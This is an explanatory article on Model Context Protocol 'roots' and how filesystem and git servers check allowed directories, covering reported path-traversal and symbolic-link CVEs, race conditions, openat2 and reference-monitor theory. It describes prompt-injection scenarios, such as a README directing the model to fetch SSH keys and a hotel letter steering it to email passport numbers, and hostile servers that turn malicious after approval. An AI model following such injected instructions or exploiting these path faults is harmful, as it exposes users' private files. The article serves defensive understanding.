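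The overlap rule seems better than both alternatives in most cases. The client can narrow the operator's list but can't add directories outside it. The main drawback is that a user who opens a project outside the startup directories has to change the command line and restart the server. The README doesn't explain why the option is off by default, but the maintainers may have wanted to avoid breaking setups that rely on replacement.

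With this option, if the client's first root lies outside every startup directory, the server ignores the root and keeps the whole startup list. In the example, opening `taxes` gives the model access to all of `notes` and `repos`, while opening `frontend` gives it access only to `frontend`. The model never gets more access than the operator allowed, but it may get more than the user expects.

An operator can mark a directory with `--read-only-dir`, and the server then refuses to write there even if the client's roots replace the rest of the list of allowed directories. If a marked directory is missing at startup, the server won't start, because skipping it could leave the directory writable. Without `--confine-roots`, a client can still add folders that the operator never mentioned, and the model can write to those unless the operator made the whole server read-only with `--read-only`.

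### Other servers' choices

Developers of other servers have settled the question in different ways:

- A filesystem server written in Rust ignores roots unless the operator turns them on with `--enable-roots`, according to Glama's *CLI Command Options*. It is also read-only by default.
- A server for Microsoft's .NET platform uses its startup arguments as an initial value, which roots then override entirely, according to NuGet's *FieldCure.Mcp.Filesystem 1.1.2*. docling-mcp cites the reference server as its model and follows the same rule.
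- An example in Dart's *file system server* (2025) reads and writes only inside the client's roots.

The same declaration can therefore have different effects on different servers. If a user opens `frontend` while each server's command line names `/home/user/repos`, the .NET server should narrow its access to `frontend`, while the Rust server with default settings keeps access to all of `repos`. The protocol has no standard way for a server to report which rule it follows, so a host can't reliably show the user how opening or closing a folder will affect access. The Rust default is easier to predict because the command line always sets the allowed directories. The reference server can give the user a tighter limit, but only if the host declares sensible roots.

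### Clients on the 2026-07-28 revision

With a client that uses the 2026-07-28 revision, the reference server never requests roots and allows only the directories named at startup. If the operator named none, every tool call returns an error explaining this. The newer README therefore recommends passing directories as command-line arguments, reversing its December 2025 advice. Model Context Protocol likewise lists server configuration among the replacements for roots.

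The README gives the new protocol as the reason and states that a connection on this revision "cannot use" roots. That is true of this server, but the Model Context Protocol still allows a server to request roots during a tool call. The maintainers could have used that exchange and evidently chose not to, which makes sense for a feature they had just deprecated.

The change can widen access without anyone editing a configuration file. Suppose a user started the server with `/home/user` because the editor's roots always narrowed it to the open project. When an editor update adopts the new revision, the server stops using roots and allows the whole home folder. The old file tools keep working, so nothing looks wrong in the editor. The newer server logs its effective directories and whether they came from the command line or from roots, but few users are likely to read the log.

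An operator can avoid this by including only the directories the work requires in the startup list. The README's configuration for Visual Studio Code uses `${workspaceFolder}`, a placeholder that the editor replaces with the path of the open folder when it launches the server. The server gets the workspace as an ordinary argument, whichever protocol revision the client uses. The list stays the same until the server restarts, even if the user opens or closes folders.

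## How the server checks each path, and where the checks failed

Comparing a requested path with the list of allowed directories is harder than it looks, because a path is only text and one file can have many paths. In 2025 a security researcher found two ways past the reference server's check, and others found related faults in the MCP project's git server.

### From a requested path to a decision

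Suppose the only allowed directory is `/home/user/repos/frontend`. A careful server takes each requested path through five steps:

1. Make the path absolute. The server replaces a leading `~` with the user's home folder and joins a relative path, such as `README.md`, to the folder its own process runs in. The program that launches the server determines that folder, so it may not be the project the user has open.
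2. Remove dot segments: `.`, which means the current folder, and the `..` used in path traversal. The path `/home/user/repos/frontend/../../taxes/2025.txt` starts inside the allowed directory but leads to `/home/user/taxes/2025.txt`.
3. Resolve symbolic links. The server asks the operating system for the file's real location, with every link along the way followed.
4. Compare by component. The server splits both paths at the slashes and checks that the requested path begins with the components `home`, `user`, `repos` and `frontend`.
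5. Treat a file that doesn't exist yet by its parent. The third step fails for a new file, because it has no real location. The server instead resolves the folder that will hold it and compares that.

The steps give these results:

| Requested path | Path that the server compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/user/repos/frontend/README.md` | The same path | Allowed |
| `/home/user/repos/frontend/../../taxes/2025.txt` | `/home/user/taxes/2025.txt` | Refused |
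| `/home/user/repos/frontend-old/README.md` | The same path, with a different fourth component | Refused |
| `/home/user/repos/frontend/logo.png`, a link to `/home/user/pictures/logo.png` | `/home/user/pictures/logo.png` | Refused |
| `/home/user/repos/frontend/new.md`, which doesn't exist yet | `/home/user/repos/frontend` | Allowed |

The user may have created the `logo.png` link on purpose, but the server has no way to check. If the model needs the file, the operator can add the pictures folder to the list.

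The reference server follows links in its startup directories as well as in the requested path, so that it can compare them correctly. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a server resolved only the requested path, it would compare `/private/tmp/notes.txt` with `/tmp` and wrongly refuse the request.

Removing `..` as text can also give a different file from the one the operating system would open. Suppose `assets` is a symbolic link in the project that points to `/home/user/pictures`. The operating system follows the link first, so it resolves `assets/../logo.png` to `/home/user/logo.png`, while the text method gives the `logo.png` in the project folder. This does no harm as long as the server opens the cleaned path and not the original string.

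Developers can use `safe_join`, a function in the MCP project's Python library that joins a requested path to a base folder, resolves the result and checks that it is still inside that folder. According to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, `safe_join` rejects absolute paths because Python silently drops the base folder when a program joins an absolute path to it. A simpler function in the same module looks only for `..` components that climb above the starting point. It correctly accepts `a/../b` and a file named `1.0..2.0`, but it can't detect links because it doesn't check the disk.

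### Similar folder names: CVE-2025-53110

Before July 2025, the reference server did the fourth step by testing whether the text of the requested path began with the text of an allowed directory's path. Beber reproduces the code in *EscapeRoute*, his account of the two faults for the security company Cymulate. Because `/home/user/repos/frontend-old/README.md` begins with `/home/user/repos/frontend`, the server treated the old copy of the project as part of the allowed one, and the model could list, read and change files there.

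The fault exposed only paths whose text starts with the allowed directory's path. Such paths aren't rare, since people often name a folder by adding to the name of another, as in `project-backup` or `work-private`.

The usual fix is to require that the requested path either equal the allowed directory or begin with that directory followed by a separator. A third-party filesystem server whose source Glama hosts does this. The sibling `frontend-old/` fails the test because it doesn't begin with `frontend/`. The code treats the top of the filesystem, `/`, and a Windows drive such as `C:\` separately because both already end in a separator, and adding a second would make the server reject every path inside them.

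### A refusal that the server discarded: CVE-2025-53109

The second fault was in the handling of symbolic links. In pseudocode, the old check worked like this:

```
validate(path):
    full = absolute form of path, without dot segments
    if full does not begin with the text of an allowed directory:
        refuse
    try:
        real = full, with every symbolic link followed
        if real does not begin with the text of an allowed directory:
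            raise "access denied"
        return real
    on any error:                                  # meant for new files
        parent = real location of the folder that holds full
        if parent does not begin with the text of an allowed directory:
            refuse
        return full
```

The link `logo.png` in the project points to the pictures folder. The server follows the link, finds that the real location is outside the allowed directory, and raises an error. That error should end the call, but the server raises it inside the `try` block, so the code after `on any error` catches it. The developers wrote that code for files that don't exist yet, so it checks only the parent folder. The parent is `/home/user/repos/frontend`, which passes. The function then returns the path of the link itself, and when the tool opens that path, the operating system follows the link to the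 pictures folder.

So the server detected the link and then discarded the result. The fix is to run the fallback only when the error means that the file doesn't exist. But a link to a missing file outside the allowed directory produces the same error, and writing through the link would create that file. The way the server writes files has to prevent this, and the maintainers changed it at the same time.

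This fault could give access to any file the server's account could open, but only if a folder the server accepted contained a suitable link. Beber showed that the two faults together could allow arbitrary code to run under the server's account. He also reported that in one test the model, Claude, had already accessed the folder when it checked the list of allowed directories and commented that it might have found a security vulnerability.

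### Dates, scores and affected versions

Beber found and reported both faults on 30 March 2025. Anthropic, which then maintained the server, acknowledged the reports on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July. GitHub published an advisory for each fault the same day, and records in CVE, the public catalogue of known security faults, followed on 2 July.

OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), copies of the two advisories in an open vulnerability database, both give a severity of 7.3 out of 10 (High) on version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scores are equal because GitHub made identical assumptions for both faults, including that an attacker needs no account on the machine and only passive involvement from the user. That fits a case in which the model reads a document containing an attacker's instructions and follows them. Beber's post,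 which the vulnerability tracker Intruder quotes, gave the link fault 8.4. His ranking seems more informative than the equal scores, since the link fault potentially exposed everything in the account, while the other exposed folders with similar names.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) list versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected. There are two version numbers because the package has used two numbering schemes. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), which carries the text of the CVE record, gives 0.6.4 instead of 0.6.3. By either account, versions 2025.7.1 and later are fixed.

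GitLab lists a separate code change for each fault. According to *CVE-2025-53110*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, the repair also changed how the server writes files. The server now creates a new file in a mode that fails if a file or link with that name already exists, including a link to a missing file. To change an existing file, it writes a temporary file and renames it over the old one. A rename replaces a link instead of following it.

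The new method can cause problems for some programs because a rename puts a different file in place of the old one. If a user has shared a single file with a container, for example, the container may go on showing the old contents. A community variant hosted by Glama avoids this by writing into the existing file, and its description indicates that the official server still used renames in version 2026.7.10. A developer who writes in place has to guard against links in some other way.

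### Four faults in the git server

The MCP project also maintains a server for Git, the version-control program. Its tools work on a repository, a folder whose history Git records. Between December 2025 and February 2026 the project published four faults in it:

| Fault | Tool or option | What the server didn't check | Repair | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init` | Where it created a new repository | The maintainers removed the tool | 2025.9.25 |
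| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff`, `git_checkout` | Whether an argument was really a command-line option | The server rejects arguments that begin with a hyphen and confirms that the others name a version in the repository | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | `--repository` | Whether each call stayed in the repository named at startup | The server resolves both paths, including links, and compares them | 2025.12.18 |
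| CVE-2026-27735 | `git_add` | Whether the files lay inside the repository | The server hands the files to Git's own command line, which refuses outside paths | 2026.1.14 |

According to The Hacker News (2026), a researcher reported the first three vulnerabilities in June 2025. Their official records date from 17 December. The records for the second and third list 2025.12.17 as the fixed version but include advice to upgrade once it is released. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* and *CVE-2025-68145* list the later version shown in the table.

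The first fault involved `git_init`, which creates an empty repository. The server's other tools required an existing repository, which kept them out of ordinary folders. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that `git_init` could create a repository in any folder the server could reach, which opened that folder to the other tools.

In CVE-2025-68144, the two tools passed the model's text straight to the `git` command, which reads text that begins with a hyphen as an option. Some options name a file to write to, so a call could overwrite arbitrary files, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). A path check would have missed this, because the developers had no reason to treat the argument as a path.

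The third fault is the most similar to the problem with roots, because the server's tools didn't enforce a boundary that the operator had declared. An operator could start the server with `--repository` to restrict it to one repository, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records that the server didn't compare the repository named in later calls with that setting.

The December repair compared repositories but not the individual files inside a request. The `git_add` tool, which marks files for inclusion in the next saved version, still accepted a path such as `../notes/todo.txt` because it used a Python library function that didn't enforce the repository's boundary. According to the advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27735*, a later commit and push could then send the file's contents elsewhere. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), is dated 25 February 2026, about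 six weeks after the repaired version.

All four faults rate as Medium on CVSS version 4. The Hacker News gives the `git_init` fault 8.8 (High) on version 3, compared with 6.5 on version 4. Readers comparing faults should therefore use scores from the same version or look at which files each fault exposed.

### A shared check and separate checks

In the November 2025 copy of the filesystem server's main file, Glama's *index.ts*, 13 of the 14 tools take a path, and all 13 check it with the same function, `validatePath`. The remaining tool only lists the allowed directories. A mistake in `validatePath` therefore affected all 13 tools at once, and one repair protected them all. In the git server, the four faults were in different tools and options, and each needed its own repair.

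A shared function protects only the file operations that go through it. In the November copy, `list_directory_with_sizes` checks the folder it lists, but then gets the size of each entry without checking the entry's path. For the `logo.png` link, it would report the size of the picture outside the allowed directory. This leaks very little, but it shows how easily a developer can miss one operation in an otherwise correct tool. By contrast, `directory_tree` calls `validatePath` again for each subfolder.

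A path check can be wrong even when it is all in one place. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7400* (2026) concerns another developer's unrelated filesystem server, whose `is_path_allowed` function let paths escape the allowed directories. The record dates from April 2026, nine months after the reference server's repair.

These failures support using one shared check instead of separate ones, though either kind can have faults in its implementation. The developers of these servers knew they needed a boundary, and in several cases had written one. The faults came from text comparison, error handling, an argument that could act as an option, and a library function with no check of its own. A user who reads that a tool "only works within allowed directories" can't see any of these details.

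### The gap between the check and the use

Even a correct check describes the disk only as it was when the check ran. In the November 2025 source, the tool that reads a text file calls `validatePath` and then passes the resulting path to a separate function that opens the file. The operating system resolves the whole path again when it opens the file, and the disk may have changed since the check. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

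Suppose the model asks for `/home/user/repos/frontend/docs/intro.md`. The server finds that `docs` is an ordinary folder and approves the path. Before the server opens the file, another program replaces `docs` with a link to `/home/user/private`, which also contains an `intro.md`. The server then reads the private file. Having the check return the resolved path doesn't prevent this, because that path is still text and now leads to the private file.

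The interval is usually very short, but a program can try the swap many times. The swap could also happen by accident. Git can store symbolic links, so a user who switches branches while a tool call is running may replace a folder with a link.

The race is useful to an attacker who can write inside the allowed directory but has less access than the server, such as another user of a shared folder or a program in a container with access only to the project folder. A hostile program running under the user's own account gains nothing from the race, since it can read the private file directly.

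In July 2025, the maintainers narrowed the gap for writes by using temporary files and renames. This addressed the case Miggo describes, in which someone replaces the file itself with a link after the check. A rename still passes through the parent folders, so the change doesn't protect against someone swapping `docs`, and it doesn't protect reads at all.

The Model Context Protocol's Python library has the same limit. The documentation for `safe_join` describes its link check as "point-in-time" and warns that the function won't detect a directory being swapped for a link before the program opens the file. It recommends opening the file with `O_NOFOLLOW`, an option that refuses symbolic links, or using the operating system's own means of confining a path. But `O_NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last component of a path, so it would catch a swapped `intro.md` but not a swapped directory such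 as `docs`, which is the case the warning describes.

### Opening a file beneath a directory with openat2

On Linux, a server can close this gap by having the kernel check and open the path in one operation. The system call `openat2` has done this since version 5.6 of the kernel. The server first opens the allowed directory and keeps the file descriptor, a number that refers to the open directory itself and not to its name. It then asks for a file relative to that directory. In simplified form:

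```
dir  = open("/home/user/repos/frontend")
file = openat2(dir, "docs/intro.md",
               RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
read from file
```

With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel refuses to open the file if any component of the path leads outside `dir`. If someone has replaced `docs` with a link to the private folder, the call fails with the error `EXDEV`. If the call succeeds, `file` refers to the opened file, and later changes to the names on disk don't affect which file the server reads. The call may also fail with `EAGAIN` when the kernel can't rule out that a `..` component escaped during a simultaneous change. The program may then try again, according to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*.

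The option is stricter than the five steps in that it rejects every absolute symbolic link, even one whose target is inside the allowed directory. A link in `docs` to `/home/user/repos/frontend/README.md` would fail, while a relative link to `../README.md` would work. Another option, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, rejects all symbolic links, but the manual page advises against using it indiscriminately because such links are common.

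The second option in the example blocks magic links, special entries that mostly appear under `/proc` and can lead a program out of a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but the manual page recommends setting the second option explicitly in case that changes.

The earlier `openat` call made it hard to add such protections safely. The developer who proposed `openat2`, cyphar, pointed out that `openat` ignores options it doesn't recognise, so a program could request a new security option on an old kernel and get neither protection nor a warning. `openat2` returns an error instead. FreeBSD's first version of this kind of protection, `O_BENEATH`, had a bug that made it insecure, and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement that behaves like the Linux one.

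`openat2` has practical limits for tool servers:

- It only opens files. To rename or delete one safely, the server has to open the parent folder this way and then use other calls that work relative to it.
- It doesn't detect a hard link, which is a second name for the same file, because there is no other path to follow. Another option, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, covers the related case of a different filesystem attached inside the directory.
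- The standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it, so a program must make the system call directly. The reference server runs on Node.js and would presumably need a native component, as well as another method for Windows and macOS.

`openat2` makes a careful server's check more reliable, but each developer decides whether to use it, so the boundary stays advisory for the server.

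### How common path faults are

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and kept the 24 that concerned the protocol, as of February 2026. The filtering took three stages because "MCP" has other meanings and a keyword search returns many unrelated vulnerabilities. Most of the 24 were rated High or Critical. Path traversal, command injection and remote code execution were the three most common types and together made up most of the entries.

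*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers. It confirmed 640 that anyone could reach over the internet and ran its full set of tests, covering ten categories of fault, on 414 of them. GitHub registered advisories for 68 of the vulnerabilities the study found, but that total is for all ten categories, not just path faults. The servers were remote, so a path fault in one exposes the operator's files.

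*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, has an entry for path traversal that closely matches the faults recorded in the official servers. Its examples include tools that don't check paths, tools that check a path before resolving its links, and tools with access to a whole home folder when they need one subfolder. It describes missing validation as frequent, but it is meant to define threats, not count them. *MCP-in-SoS* (March 2026), an assessment of open-source servers, found no earlier systematic study of faults in their code.

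These studies support the claim that path faults are among the main types of reported MCP vulnerability, but they don't establish what share of local servers has one. CVE records include only faults that someone found and reported, and the MCP project's own servers attract more scrutiny than small servers with few users. For most small servers, the lack of a CVE probably means only that no outside researcher has examined them.

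## What roots guarantee against mistakes, faulty servers and hostile servers

A server's path check can limit the model but not the server itself, which opens files directly. A computer security test for such arrangements dates from 1972, when James Anderson and a panel of specialists studied how US Air Force staff with different security clearances could safely share one computer.

### The reference monitor test

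Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building secure systems around a reference monitor. This compares every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The mechanism that does the comparing has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every access. If some programs can bypass the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
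- It resists tampering, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data on a device, and the operating system mostly ran with that hardware check switched off, so the machine didn't check every access. The operating system didn't meet the requirements as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

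Anderson showed the list of permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. The roots a client declares to a server are like one row of that table with the cells left blank, because a root carries no access rights.

### Where the check can sit

Declaring a root does not by itself check any access, so it fails the requirement to check every access, and there is no checking mechanism to tamper with or verify.

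If the server checks paths against its roots, the model faces an enforced limit. Anderson thought a similar design, the query system, could be secure even on the machines of 1972. In a query system, users can only send queries to a database, and the query program checks each one. He said the program had to check every reference to the data, and users could have no other facilities and no way to write programs. He also warned that a developer could hide a "trap door" in the query program, so everyone who built or maintained it had to be trustworthy.

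A filesystem server is in much the same position as the query program, with the model as the user. The conditions hold if the server's tools are the model's only way to reach files, but fail if the model also has a tool that runs commands. Resistance to tampering depends on the root. If the only root is `/home/user/repos/frontend`, the model can't change the server's code. If it is `/home/user`, the model may be able to, because `npx`, which starts the reference server, by default keeps downloaded packages in a hidden folder under the user's home. The model could edit the server's code with the server's own write tool, and the change would take effect at the next start.

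The path check in a server like this is short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, so it can be verified, but that doesn't mean anyone has done so. The two faults that Beber reported in 2025 were in code of about that size.

The same check fails the test outright for the server, because the server itself applies the boundary that is meant to limit it.

The host can also inspect a tool call before sending it. The model can't avoid this check, since all its calls go through the host. One check in the host also covers every connected server, so the user doesn't depend on each server's developer to write a correct one. Model Context Protocol recommends a version that relies on a person: clients SHOULD show tool inputs to the user before calling the server, to avoid malicious or accidental leaks of data. A host could instead compare paths with the roots automatically. How well that works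 depends on the tool, as these hypothetical calls show:

| Tool and arguments | What the host can check |
|---|---|
| `read_text_file`, path `/home/user/taxes/2025.txt` | The path lies outside the root, so the host can refuse |
| `run_command`, command `cd ~ && cat taxes/2025.txt` | The host has to work out what the shell command would open |
| `index_project`, no arguments | Nothing, because the server chooses which files to read |

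Even in the first row, the host must identify the text as a path. A tool's input format normally marks it only as a string, and the server supplies the argument's name and description. Servers can also attach annotations describing a tool's behaviour, such as a claim that it only reads, but clients MUST treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. So a host can check the tools of a server it knows, but has to guess which arguments are paths when the server is unfamiliar.

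Some companies put the check in a gateway, a separate program between the host and its servers. According to PolicyLayer's *What are MCP Roots?*, its own commercial gateway can deny or log calls whose arguments reach outside an approved scope. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing, with partial benefits at best.

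A host or gateway can soundly limit the model. But neither sees what the server's process does between receiving a call and answering it, so neither meets the requirement to check every access the server makes.

### Five cases

In the cases below, the user has opened `/home/user/repos/frontend`, the client uses protocol revision 2025-11-25 or earlier, and the developer wrote the server to follow roots.

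| Case | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model picks the wrong path | The client, from the user's open folder | The server | The server refuses, and the model can try again |
| Prompt injection steers the model | The client, from the user's open folder | The server | The server refuses paths outside the root but allows everything inside it |
| The server's check has a fault | The client, from the user's open folder | The server, incorrectly | The server refuses most outside paths and opens some |
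| The server is hostile | The client, but the server can ignore it | Nobody | The server can open anything the user's account can |
| The client declares too broad a root | The client, too generously | The server, correctly | The server allows the whole of the broad root |

Roots work best when the model mistakenly picks a path outside them. Suppose the root is the `frontend` repository and the user asks for a change to the login page. The model, which saw the backend repository earlier in the conversation, tries to edit `/home/user/repos/backend/src/login.ts`. A server that respects roots refuses and reports the refusal as a tool error. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and the model will probably find the right file on its next attempt. A server that ignores roots would make the edit, and the user might not notice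 until something in the backend breaks. Roots don't help with either server if the model changes the wrong file inside `frontend`.

**Prompt injection.** Text in the data that the model reads can make it follow someone else's instructions. If a README tells the model to fetch the user's private key from `/home/user/.ssh`, the server refuses the request, as it would if the model had made it by mistake. The attacker can still use everything inside the root.

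Sensitive data can leak even when a server stays within its roots. The official Model Context Protocol guide describes a travel agent whose MCP client declares three roots, one of them a folder of customers' passports and travel documents. Suppose a hotel's confirmation letter, saved in the planning folder, contains hidden instructions for the model to add passport numbers to the itinerary, which the agent then emails to the hotel. Every file involved is inside the roots, so a server that enforces them would still allow the access.

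An attacker can also use write access inside the root to act outside it. If the model changes a test script in `frontend` and the user later runs it, the script runs with the user's full access.

A fault in a server's path check matters less for accidents than for attacks. A model that picks a path by mistake is unlikely to hit a gap that depends on an unusual symbolic link, but an attacker will look for one. Faults involving similar folder names are an exception, because a model might well choose an old copy such as `frontend-old` by accident. In either case, the user gets no sign of the fault, because the server appears to refuse paths outside the roots as it should.

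Testing gives limited reassurance. By 1972 the US military was using "tiger teams" to try to break into its own systems, and Anderson pointed out that if a team failed to get in, the state of the system's security would still be unknown.

A hostile local server runs code of its author's choosing from the moment it starts. It can apply the roots correctly to every tool call, and list the allowed directories accurately when asked, while copying the user's documents elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's security policy doesn't treat this as a vulnerability in the protocol's official libraries, on the grounds that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Under the policy, anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing the isolation.

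A server can also become hostile after the user has approved it, and roots give no protection against this. The NSA warns that a server's behaviour can change without a new review. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a harmful one after the second use.

Roots do not protect files when the declared root is too broad. If the user starts the editor in `/home/user`, the client may declare the whole home folder as a root. A correct server then allows the model to open private keys, tax returns and every project, though nothing has malfunctioned. A reference monitor given the same list would also allow this, because it only enforces the permissions it receives. Safeguards that can catch the error earlier include a consent prompt, a startup option such as the reference server's `--confine-roots`, and a host that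 declines to declare a home folder, but the protocol requires none of them.

In all five cases the client sets the limit. A host or gateway that inspects arguments can refuse some of the model's calls, but the protocol leaves the rest of the enforcement to the server. Users can therefore rely on roots only as far as they trust each server's developer to be honest and to write a correct check.

### The case for roots as accident prevention

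The Model Context Protocol guide to client features makes only modest claims for roots. It describes three uses: telling servers where to focus, helping well-behaved servers stay in bounds, and managing project boundaries as the user moves between folders. It says roots work best when servers are trusted or vetted, users understand that roots are advisory, and the aim is to prevent accidents rather than stop malicious behaviour. For security itself, the guide points to the operating system.

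Roots are useful even when every server is honest, because users are still exposed to the model's mistakes every day. The client usually already knows which folder is open, so it can declare that folder as a root without any effort from the user. The model can't change the list of roots, so an injected instruction can't expand it simply by asking the model to.

Roots can also identify the user's current project, which a sandbox usually can't. An administrator might confine a server to `/home/user/repos` when it starts, which protects the rest of the account. But the sandbox doesn't distinguish the current project from the 20 others in that folder, and changing a process's limits while it runs is often awkward or impossible. Roots can change whenever the user opens or closes a folder. Combining roots for the current task with a sandbox that allows access to everything the server might ever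 need gives more protection than the sandbox alone.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, found that the controls in commercial systems existed "to contain accidents or errors", because their designers had assumed that nobody would attack on purpose. He accepted that such systems gave limited protection against accidental violations, but objected to relying on them when one of the users might be malicious. The Air Force at the time made the weak controls tolerable by clearing every user of a machine to the highest level of information on it. Vetting a server before installing it does a similar job for roots.

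The hardest condition to meet is that users understand that roots are advisory. A host may list folders without showing whether each server follows the list, and most people would read that list as a permission setting. Someone who believes this may install a server they would otherwise have avoided. The guide supports its claims with an example but gives no figures on how many accidents roots prevent, so it's hard to weigh that benefit against the false confidence. For users who install only vetted servers, the benefit seems likely to outweigh the false confidence.

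### Whether a MUST would have fixed the problem

The specification says that servers SHOULD, rather than MUST, respect roots because, according to the maintainers, servers run code the client can't control. By that reasoning, changing the wording to MUST would not make roots a real boundary.

The Model Context Protocol project has already tried something close to this. Since the revision of 5 November 2024, the protocol's rules for tools have required servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls. The requirement is still in the 2026-07-28 revision. Even so, the project's own filesystem and git servers both opened paths outside their allowed directories by mistake, which arguably broke it.

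A MUST would have changed the five cases unevenly:

- It would have helped with wrong paths and prompt injection, because some honest developers who left roots out would have added them. A tester could also have checked compliance by declaring one folder, asking for a file in another and seeing whether the server refused.
- It would have helped a little with faulty checks, if such tests had included symbolic links and folders with similar names.
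- It would have done nothing about a hostile server, which could pass every test and then ignore the rule.
- It would have done nothing about a broad root, since a server that obeyed the rule would still allow everything inside it.

The client's inability to observe the server is therefore a weaker reason for using SHOULD than the guide suggests, because people can test servers before they use them. A stronger reason is that honest servers sometimes need files outside the workspace. Git normally reads the user's settings from the home folder, and a server that compiles code needs libraries installed elsewhere on the machine. A strict rule would have required exceptions for these files and a way to describe those exceptions in the protocol, while SHOULD already allows servers to use them.

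A MUST might also have worsened the misunderstanding by giving readers more reason to treat a root as a guarantee. It would probably have led more servers to follow roots, which would have helped, but users would still have needed to vet or confine servers. The NSA similarly writes that the security of MCP as a whole depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

### Documents that present roots as security boundaries

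Several published guides claim much more for roots than the maintainers do. *Using roots to enforce scope*, a page dated 18 May 2026 in Adobe's documentation for its ColdFusion web development platform, advises developers to configure roots "as strict security boundaries". It states that roots define which parts of the environment a server may access, and recommends separate roots for different kinds of tool so that a defect in one doesn't automatically expose unrelated data. Adobe's companion page on roots lists security as their first purpose and includes limiting the "tenants" (separate customers who share a system) in scope.

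Suppose a company follows this advice and runs two servers under the same account, one that analyses logs and one that exports customer records, declaring a different folder to each. The log server's process can still open the customer records, and the separate roots help only if its path check is correct. Developers who trust the page might wrongly conclude that a fault in the log server can't reach those records. They might also install a server without reviewing it, or leave a password file in the next folder. Roots can't separate tenants in a database either, because every root MUST be a `file://` address.

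The rest of Adobe's advice is sensible. It recommends pointing roots at narrow folders, keeping them away from home directories and credentials, and reviewing them whenever a new tool is added. This would reduce the harm in the broad-root case. But to get the separation Adobe promises, the company would have to apply the same narrow folders as operating-system limits on each server.

Prefactor's *MCP Roots*, a glossary entry from a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, calls roots "a security mechanism" and "a form of capability-based access control" (as reviewed on 19 July 2026). In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket, which proves that whoever presents it may use the object it names. A root isn't such a ticket, because anyone can type a `file://` address, the server never presents the root to anything, and the operating system doesn't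 require one. An open file descriptor comes much closer, because a program can use one only if the operating system has issued or passed it to that program. MCP's vocabulary may have added to the confusion, since the protocol uses "capabilities" for the optional features that a client supports, including roots.

Some descriptions of roots contradict themselves. Arcade's ToolBench page on roots states that they prevent servers from accessing files outside the intended scope, then states in the next sentence that the protocol doesn't enforce them. The official guide is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary table describes a travel server that "may be given access to a specific directory", although a local server usually has that access already.

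These errors most likely come from the old opening sentence of the Model Context Protocol's *Roots* page, which described roots as boundaries. Adobe's and Prefactor's texts are both dated before the 2026-07-28 revision, which replaced that sentence. The word SHOULD, which showed that the boundary was advisory, appeared much further down the page.

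## Adoption, deprecation and the replacements for roots

Roots can limit an honest server only if the host declares them, and most hosts never did. A copy of Model Context Protocol's community-maintained *Example Clients* list from 25 May 2026 covers 113 clients. All of them support tools, but only nine are listed as supporting roots: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, ECA, fast-agent, goose, mcp-agent, Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot, and VT Code.

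The nine clients that list roots are about 8% of those on the list, which probably understates the share of users who had a client with roots. Several clients on the list, such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, connect to remote servers and have no project folder to declare. The nine also include some of the most widely used coding tools. But Codex, Gemini CLI, Zed, Windsurf and Cline all work on local code and don't list roots.

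Some of those gaps could be oversights, since the list depends on people sending in corrections. *MCP Clients*, a page on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, compares the vendors' documentation for five clients as of October 2026. According to that documentation, Claude Code, Cursor and Visual Studio Code support roots, while the pages for Zed and Gemini CLI don't mention roots.

### Where each host gets its list

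Hosts that support roots fill the list in different ways:

| Host | Roots it declares | When the list changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The directory the session started in, plus any directories the user adds | The user adds or removes a directory |
| goose | The session's working directory only | The user switches to another directory |
| Visual Studio Code, through the editor's own MCP client | The folders open in the workspace | The user opens or closes a folder |

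In Claude Code, a user who is working in `frontend` and also needs `backend` can add it with the `/add-dir` command, and the client then declares both folders. goose's documentation describes a single root per session, so a goose user has to switch to `backend`, which removes `frontend` from the list. Both programs take their starting directory from where the user launches them in a terminal, so someone who launches either one in `/home/user` declares the whole home folder, whether or not they mean to.

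Visual Studio Code is moving away from the behaviour in the table. Its newer Copilot sessions run on a separate program that can connect to MCP servers without the editor's client. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, the folders open in the editor don't determine which roots a server receives over such a connection, so the server has to check what it receives. The older sessions, which use the editor's client, will disappear in February 2027, so servers that depend on the editor's open folders may stop receiving those folders as roots before the protocol drops roots.

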